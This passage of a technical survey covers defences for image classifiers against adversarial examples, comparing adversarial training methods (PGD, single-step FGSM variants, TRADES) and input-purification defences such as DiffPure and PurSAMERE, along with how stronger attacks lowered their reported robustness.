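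*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success rates fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. It tested random changes, masks and image corruptions, which are much easier to resist than a deliberate search for the worst change, so the result cannot be used to check the 90% estimate.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

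Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy levels off because some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, they took the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified the attacked versions.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing picture of something else. If people would have correctly classified the 7,371 test images they weren't shown, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for models. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

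All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The test was also easier for them than for the model, because the attack had targeted the model. But their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the difficulty of the original images does not fully explain their errors.

The result also shows a weakness in the argument from distances. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are separated by far more than twice the attack budget, but a picture can stop looking like a horse long before it matches any existing picture of a deer. Early results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training produce invalid images too. A model that learns to label such images as horses may well make more mistakes on ordinary deer.

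Training against other kinds of attack may not reduce clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to resist rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and its accuracy under those attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

### How much each cause contributes

Nobody has measured all of these causes on the same model, so their effects cannot simply be added up. On CIFAR-10, the strongest evidence is that limited data is a major cause. When both models in a comparison received extra images, a loss of nearly 8 points shrank by about 3. Changes to the training method have typically recovered up to about 2 points. Larger models also help, but the best results combine them with far more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

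Some loss of accuracy remains even at the largest scale. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model has a clean accuracy 2.3 points below the 96.0% of an ordinary WRN-28-10, a smaller network trained without synthetic images. Invalid images may explain part of this gap. If they do, a smaller budget or a better definition of an allowed change would reduce it. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not prove that any of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody has shown that photographs meet its premises. For now, developers can expect some loss at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

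## Adversarial training

Both defences that held up in the 2018 retest were forms of adversarial training. The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote its aim as a single formula:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss on image x with label y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

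If the worst-case loss were low enough on every image, no allowed change could fool the model. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss for a large network, so developers use the highest loss that an attack finds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They concluded that an attack using gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss, though they could not rule it out.

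### One training step

Training works through the images in batches, often of 128. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on each image, keeping the model's parameters fixed.
3. Put the attacked images through the model and compute the loss against their original labels.
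4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes the last step as

θ ← θ − η × (1/N) × Σᵢ ∇_θ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of images in the batch, δᵢ is the change the attack found for image i, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. The program then discards the attacked images. By the time the same picture comes up again, the model has changed, so the attack has to start afresh.

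The update treats each δᵢ as fixed, although the most harmful change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

A wide CIFAR-10 network trained against a seven-step PGD attack kept 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. Very small networks that could learn to read handwritten digits in ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

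### What training costs

Each attack step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The parameter update needs another of each. Ordinary training needs only the update, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as many passes. With seven steps, a one-day training job takes about eight days, and with ten steps, about eleven. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

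The multiplier applies to every training run, including those for tuning settings or checking results with a new random seed. Once trained, the model runs as fast as an undefended one of the same design.

### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training takes less time with the one-step attack FGSM, which needs only about twice the passes of ordinary training. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter reported in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that FGSM training was about as effective as PGD training when the step started from a random point. Researchers had long believed that FGSM training gave no protection against PGD.

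However, single-step training can fail without warning, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run without a random start in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the data and the next. Pan repeated the run, saving the model more often, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and the model still resisted the one-step attack, so a developer watching the training loss would have missed it. Testing with a three-step attack would not have revealed it either, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

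The collapse happens because a one-step attack tries only one change to each image, always of about the same size. The model can learn to resist changes of about that size and no others. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with one-step attacks of different sizes. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a smaller change fooled it more often than a larger one.

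A random start helps by making the total perturbation shorter on average. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, and a one-step attack relies on that linearity. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion gave this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) and showed that a random start fails at larger budgets. At a budget of 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

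Many other remedies followed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 methods, using the same network, 100 passes through the data and no extra images for each. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
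| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (a larger random start) | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against PGD attacks on held-out images, and that version predates any collapse. LIET and NuAT, two single-step methods with further safeguards, came within half a point of the best result from PGD training while taking about 40% as long. Pan and Yao used weight averaging for the single-step methods, so the lead of almost six points that LIET and NuAT have over PGD training without weight averaging is not a fair comparison.

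A method that works on one dataset may fail on another. NuAT's robust accuracy fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9%. Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM had only 1.9% robust accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Searching for better settings did not solve the problem, and some settings that worked on PathMNIST did much worse on CIFAR-10.

Their own method, SORA, changes the size of the attack step during training. It compares the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at the end. If the two agree, the loss is nearly straight and a long step is safe. The formula for the step size is

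α = α₀ / (1 − v)

where v is a running measure of agreement, α₀ is 0.02, and α may not exceed twice the perturbation budget. When v is 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. When v falls to 0, the step shrinks to about 5/255. SORA then picks a random step between 0 and α for each pixel value, so the model cannot prepare for one distance. Training computes nearly everything needed for v anyway, so the extra cost is negligible.

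With the same settings on every dataset, SORA reached 35.5% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy on PathMNIST. A closely related measure can give early warning that accuracy under FGSM and PGD will diverge in other single-step methods. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the two visibly diverged.

Pan's remedy is to undo the collapse using a moving average of the model's parameters, which changes slowly and often stays robust when the current parameters lose their robustness. After each pass through the data, the training program attacks 1,000 held-out images with PGD. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, the program replaces the parameters with their average. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points after the first bad pass in every collapse. One run finished with 50.6% robust accuracy under the 8-point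 threshold but 7.9% under a 10-point threshold, which delayed the reset by one pass.

Pan's base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the resets and in none of the four with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% robust accuracy and took 63 minutes each, about half as long as PGD training. Four runs are too few to show that the method is safe, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also fail with plain FGSM training, because the average goes wrong too. In another run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so developers should run a strong attack on the finished model whatever safeguard they use.

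### TRADES

PGD training gives the developer no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy, apart from changing the attack. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues based on their split between ordinary and boundary error, adds a setting for it. Its loss for one image is

L(f(x), y) + β × max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities for x and those for an attacked version, x′. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts.

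Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", but an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. A less confident model gives 60% and 40% for both versions, so its first term is 0.51 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the first model has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.51. With β = 6, its loss rises to 1.46, while the second model's stays at 0.51. A high β favours consistent answers even if they are less accurate or less confident.

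The attack in TRADES maximizes the divergence between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images, rather than the model's error. It must start slightly away from the original image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table shows results for six of these values, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

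| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On a larger network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%. Robust accuracy would probably be lower for all these models under AutoAttack.

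The best value of β depends on the data. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. Testing each value requires a full training run, so a developer might try 1, 3 and 6 before searching more finely.

TRADES remains a common baseline, but *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reports a loss that beat it on both clean and robust accuracy in every setting tested.

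### Robust overfitting

Training with many attack steps usually avoids a sudden collapse in robustness, but a slow decline is still possible. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to this problem, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training, often soon after the learning rate first drops, then declines while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, by contrast, extra passes through the data usually do little harm to clean accuracy.

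The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them after every pass through the rest, and keeps the version of the model that does best on them. With 49,000 training images and 1,000 held-out images, checking with a ten-step attack adds about 2% to the computation needed for ten-step training and about 11% to that needed for single-step training.

Averaging the parameters over the course of training can further improve robustness. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, where both versions already used early stopping, averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by 6.2 points. It added about a minute to the training time and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points.

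More data makes it harder for a model to memorise its training images. The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images, as Raghunathan and colleagues did in a version of their robust self-training. If no suitable images exist, developers can train a generative model on the original training set and use it to produce new ones. Training on these images takes a lot of computation because each one needs its own attack. With a ten-step attack, one pass through 50 million synthetic images takes as much computation as 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

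Synthetic data also complicates comparisons. Pan and Yao warn that hundreds of millions of generated images can make training and test data harder to separate, which may inflate robustness scores, so they banned extra data from their benchmark. A developer who wants the most robust model can still use synthetic images, but should check the model's robustness on newly collected pictures.

### The leading models

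According to Bunzel, a method called MeanSparse produced the most robust model in all four RobustBench settings he examined in July 2026.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

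Swin-L is a large vision transformer, a different type of network from the wide residual networks in the other rows.

Sajjad Amini and colleagues introduced MeanSparse in 2024 as an addition to models that have already had adversarial training. When an internal feature of the network takes a value close to its average, MeanSparse replaces that value with the average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and leaves larger ones unchanged. For the first row of the table, Amini's team applied it to the record CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1.

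Most of the robustness therefore comes from the original training. MeanSparse replaces a range of values with a constant, which can mask gradients, so anyone who picks it for the small gain should test it with an adaptive attack.

Training with large amounts of extra data is less common on ImageNet. Bunzel lists 29 of the 30 defended ImageNet models as using no additional data. His list ends in 2024, so stronger models may exist outside the leaderboard.

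### Adjusting the balance without retraining

MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. In its simplest form, such a combination averages the two models' probabilities:

p = (1 − α) × p_ordinary + α × p_robust

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary model, and setting it to 1 gives the robust one. The operator can choose any value in between without retraining either model.

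Averaging works best if the robust model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the ordinary model gives an unaltered picture of a cat a 99% probability of "cat", while the robust model gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 55%. With a weight of α = 0.8 on the robust model, the combination gives "cat" 56%. An attacker then alters another cat picture so that the ordinary model gives "dog" 99%. If the robust model still gives "cat" 70%, the combination again gives "cat" 56%. Lowering α to 0.5 would raise the probability of "cat" to 72% for the first picture but reduce it to 36% for the second, which would then be misclassified.

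MixedNUTS improves on a plain average by first transforming the robust model's scores to make it more confident in answers it is likely to get right. This mixed system lost the least clean accuracy in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison on CIFAR-10, scoring about 95.2%, compared with 93.6% for the MeanSparse model.

The operator has to run two networks on every input, which adds computing time and memory. The operator also has to test robustness separately for each value of α by attacking the combined system, because an attack on either network alone could miss a change that fools the combination.

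### When to choose adversarial training

Adversarial training is a natural first choice when a team trains its own image classifier, cannot control the inputs, and can describe the expected attack as a small change under a known norm. It suits systems that need fast predictions because it adds no computation at prediction time. It is also easier to test than many defences because the trained model normally meets RobustBench's conditions.

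A team with limited computing power can begin with a single-step method, provided it checks the model regularly with PGD and tests the final version with AutoAttack. A multi-step method is safer if the computing budget is large or the images differ from those in the usual benchmarks. Before a full run, the team can train a smaller network both ways to estimate the loss of clean accuracy.

Adversarial training is impractical for a team that lacks the training data or can only access the model through someone else's service. It may also cost too much for a very large model, which is already expensive to train once. A network that fits on a small device may be too small to learn a robust decision boundary.

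Adversarial training is harder with text than with images. At TextFooler's average number of queries per film review, generating new attacks on 10,000 reviews would take more than 11 million queries for each pass through the data. A model also learns to resist the attacks used in its training but may remain weak against others, so the team may have to retrain it if the threat model changes.

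## Transforming or purifying the input

A team that cannot retrain its classifier can add a preprocessing step meant to remove an attacker's changes from each input. If g is this step and f is the classifier, the defended model computes f(g(x)) for an input x. The same step can protect several classifiers and, unlike adversarial training, usually doesn't require its developer to choose an attack or a norm in advance. However, the step runs on every input, including those no one has attacked, and may remove details that the classifier needs.

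### Compressing and rebuilding images

The simplest transformations are ordinary image processing. JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Adversarial changes often consist of fine patterns, so compression removes part of them. Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, such as 8 instead of 256.

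Chuan Guo and colleagues tested both steps in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, an ICLR 2018 paper, along with random cropping and two ways of rebuilding the image. Total-variation smoothing keeps a random selection of pixels and finds the image z that minimises

‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ × TV(z)

Here m is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The result matches the kept pixels of x, and λ sets how smooth it is. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of clean images, picking at random among the closest matches. The new image contains only clean patches, but an attacker can still influence which ones the program picks.

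The strongest of these transformations kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks computed on the classifier alone, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues retested the transformations in 2018. They used BPDA against JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, EOT against cropping, and both against smoothing and quilting.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the robustness of JPEG compression as a defence depends on the attack. They compressed ImageNet images before a ResNet-50 classified them, and ran ten steps of PGD in each test.

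| How the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| On the classifier alone | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| Treating JPEG as if it changed nothing (BPDA) | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Through a smooth version of JPEG | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Through a network trained to imitate JPEG (BPDA) | 5.2% | 0.2% |

With 400 steps through the smooth version, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 0.3%.

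### Why rounding and randomness do not stop an attacker

Rounding input values erases some small changes and enlarges others. Suppose a developer rounds values between 0 and 1 to the nearest of eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on), and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Raising 0.40 to 0.43 has no effect, because both round to 0.429. But 0.49 rounds to 0.429 and 0.52 rounds to 0.571, so a change of 0.03 becomes a change of 0.14.

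If the values are evenly spread, the attacker can push about 22% of them over a boundary, and each of these jumps by 0.143. The average shift is 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore does not protect a classifier that adds up weighted values, although it does remove the gradient.

In its simplest form, BPDA gets around the missing gradient by treating the defence as if it left the image unchanged. This works when the transformed image resembles the original, which it must for the classifier to recognise the image.

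An attacker can defeat random cropping by averaging gradients over many crops. The gradient from one crop has a part that all crops share and a part specific to that crop. Averaging over 20 crops keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest by a factor of about √20, or 4.5. This helps the attacker find a change that works on most crops, without having to predict the next one. A random defence protects the model only if no such change exists within the attacker's perturbation budget.

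### Feature squeezing and rejection

Some developers use these transformations to detect attacks. In feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017, the system classifies each image as received and again after reducing its colour depth or smoothing it. It then adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

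An ordinary picture of a cat might score 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" before squeezing, and 85% and 15% after, a total difference of 0.10. An attacked picture might go from 5% "cat" and 95% "dog" to 70% and 30%, a total difference of 1.30, so a threshold of 1 would separate the two.

An attacker who knows about the squeezing can look for an image that the model misclassifies both before and after squeezing. Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that small changes to an image are enough to defeat the detector this way. Tramèr and colleagues defeated four later detectors, which suggests that the problem is not specific to squeezing.

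False alarms limit the usefulness of even an effective detector. Suppose one catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images. If 1 input in 100 is an attack, then among 10,000 inputs it flags 85 attacks and 495 ordinary images, so about six in seven alarms are false. Rejecting every flagged image could also lower clean accuracy by up to 5 points. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *FlowPure* (2025), which introduces a purifier that can also detect attacks, reports both rates.

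### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure, the defence introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses one to purify inputs in three steps:

1. Mix the input x with random noise z, giving √α × x + √(1 − α) × z. A smaller α means more noise.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps.
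3. Pass the result to the classifier.

A common setting for CIFAR-10 uses the first 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels, which makes α about 0.90. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the maximum change of 0.063 that an attack of 8/255 can make to each value.

The attack is still present across the image as a whole because, as in the panda example, its many small coordinated changes add up while random noise mostly cancels out. In a sum of all 3,072 values, each multiplied by the sign of the attacker's change to it, the attack would shift the total about ten times as much as the noise typically does. Much of the protection therefore has to come from denoising, which draws the image back towards something typical of clean pictures.

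The DiffPure paper proves that adding noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, as measured by the KL divergence between their distributions. It also proves that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. If no noise is added, the output is the attacked image. Too much noise destroys the details that identify the subject, so the diffusion model may turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.

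Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, increased the number of noise levels from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients rose at first. Developers have to find the best setting by testing, and a setting tuned against a weak attack may be wrong for a strong one.

### How DiffPure's robustness shrank

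To attack a purifier properly, a tester needs the gradient of the whole system, including every denoising step. The usual way to compute it stores all the intermediate results, which can take more memory than a graphics card has. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists this memory use as one of three obstacles to standard attacks, along with randomness and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps.

DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps so that the calculation fitted in memory. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) saved the image after each step outside the graphics card, then recomputed the steps one at a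 time during the backward pass. This gives the exact gradient with constant memory, but takes about twice as long.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a WRN-28-10 classifier. "Averaged" means the attack averages its gradients over 20 random draws at each step.

| Tester | Attack | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
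| Lee and Kim | PGD, averaged | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Fewer, longer steps | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, averaged | Fewer, longer steps | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Auto-PGD, averaged | Exact | 42.8% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, averaged | Exact | 41.8% |

Changing only the gradient method lowered Lee and Kim's PGD result by 27.5 points. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained models, was much weaker than PGD here. Du and colleagues used only 510 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the gap between their figures and Lee and Kim's lowest may be sampling error. Using exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, *ADBM* (2024) also found robust accuracy of 41% to 46%, depending on how the diffusion model removes noise.

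BPDA, which works so well against JPEG, is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. When Du and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with it, DiffPure appeared to keep 86.1%. Several other purifiers had relied on BPDA for their robustness claims, and they lost even more when testers computed gradients through the purifier:

| Purifier | Under BPDA | With gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
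| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% (PGD, averaged) |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% (PGD, averaged) |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0% (the better of PGD and AutoAttack) |
| An energy-based purifier with 1,500 steps | 54.9% | 6.1% (PGD, averaged) |

The first three rows come from Lee and Kim and the last from Du and colleagues, who retrained the energy-based purifier with a smoother internal function before attacking it.

The DiffPure paper reported 40.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50. Du and colleagues measured 22% under 50 steps of PGD with averaged gradients, but they tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about ±8 points.

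### Counting errors when the answer varies

With a randomised purifier, a model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. If a tester checks the image after each of 20 attack steps and stops at the first error, the tester has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of recording a successful attack, even if the attack made no progress.

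Stopping at the first error affected the published *DiffAttack* result, which put DiffPure's accuracy at 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved its images and classified each one using the average over 50 fresh purifications. Accuracy was 61.6%, so the attack was weaker than it had seemed. Stopping early is reasonable only if a real attacker could keep resubmitting an image until one attempt worked.

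Averaging 50 purifications of each image also reduces DiffPure's loss of clean accuracy, from 6.1 percentage points to 1.8 on Du and colleagues' 510 images, but the purifier must run 50 times per image instead of once. The classifier scored 95.1% undefended, 89.0% with a single purification and 93.3% with averaging.

If the attacker learns the random numbers in advance, little robustness remains. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, list 16.8% robustness for one version of DiffPure under a 20-step attack of this kind, which they describe as BPDA. A defender may legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, so this figure is not a fair estimate of ordinary performance, but it does show how much of the protection depends on keeping them secret.

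A purifier also needs a generative model that suits the images. Du and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy was 82.8%, but accuracy under averaged PGD was only 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for the same type of model trained on CIFAR-10. A team without a good generative model for its own data would have to train one, which makes purification much less convenient.

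### Compression that invents realistic detail

Ordinary compression leaves blur and blocky edges that can confuse a classifier. Newer compression models are neural networks, and some replace discarded detail with plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree. Räber and colleagues tested whether this realism makes attacks harder by passing ImageNet images through CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable realism setting, before a ResNet-50 classified them.

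The table shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255, with gradients computed through the compression model.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism helps even after accounting for the higher clean accuracy, since the high-realism version keeps 31% of its correct answers after 400 attack steps, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. But the ten-step result, which Räber and colleagues use to compare CRDR with diffusion purifiers, is nearly double the 400-step result. At 8/255, the high-realism version's accuracy fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 6.5% after 400.

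The same experiments include a clear case of gradient masking. A compression model called Hyperprior kept 78.8% accuracy against PGD attacks that used its own gradients, but only 1.0% when the attacker used a network trained to imitate it. Attacks computed on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 48.8%, so even an attacker unaware of the defence did better than one using its gradients. Räber and colleagues confirmed the masking by replacing the gradients with random numbers, which made almost no difference.

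Short attacks also make purifiers look more robust than they are in newer applications. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web page screenshots that AI agents use to make decisions. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for one purifier and 2.5 for another. The test covered only 20 pages, and the 15-point estimate has a range of 2.5 to 30.

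CRDR does not combine well with adversarial training. When Räber and colleagues used it to preprocess inputs for 11 leading RobustBench models, accuracy fell for all of them.

### Purifying in a single pass

Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each image eight times, with a gradually changing amount of noise. It reached 55.8% accuracy under averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, but it is very slow. Räber and colleagues also object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure, without designing a new one. In a small trial by Räber and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20%.

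*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses one pass with much more noise. To preserve the image's content, it pulls the image towards a random point near the input while the diffusion model denoises it. It doesn't use the input itself as the target because the input may contain the attack. The pulling stops before denoising ends. Without that early stop, accuracy under attack was close to zero, because the diffusion model rebuilt the attacker's changes.

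On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD has 90.2% clean accuracy, 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.5% under averaged PGD. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture has 87.5% clean accuracy, 63.4% under AutoAttack and 66.0% under PGD. NADD is more accurate under AutoAttack, but a worst-case comparison should use the lower result for each defence, and by that measure adversarial training leads by about 4 points. NADD's true figure may be lower, because Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to it for future work.

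Their ImageNet record is also doubtful. They report 44.2% for NADD under AutoAttack and compare it with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's method under the same attack. But *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) lists that 42.2% as a result under averaged PGD, which is usually the harder test for a purifier.

A still faster approach uses a consistency model, which learns to turn a noisy image into a clean one in one or a few steps. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) trains such a model on attacked images. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reports 75.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and 74.2% under 200 steps at 8/255. Doubling the perturbation limit should lower accuracy far more than that, so the attack was probably not working well against the purifier. Another attack, Diff-PGD, reduced accuracy to 63.0% at 8/255 in ten steps. Until someone tests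 DBLP with exact gradients, its robustness figures are not comparable with the retested results for DiffPure.

### PurSAMERE

Hoang and colleagues remove randomness altogether. Their purifier, PurSAMERE, searches near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct well. It minimises

R(x) = (1/σ²) × average of ‖x − D(x + σz)‖²

where z is random noise, σ is its strength and D is the denoising network's estimate of the clean image. Typical images tend to have a low R, and attacked ones a higher R.

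The search goes through 232 noise strengths, from large to small. At each one, it moves a set distance in the direction that raises R, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the image. This favours regions where R stays low all around, because an isolated dip may be an error in the network. The noise samples are fixed in advance, so the same input always gives the same output.

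A search radius limits the ℓ2 distance between the purified image and the input. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both attacks use 20 PGD steps, and the BPDA attacker also knows the fixed noise samples.

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

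Widening the search radius from 2 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raises accuracy under BPDA by 20.9 points. An attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm, so a radius of 2 barely allows the search to reach the original image. Against attackers who don't know about the purifier, the smallest radius is best on both measures.

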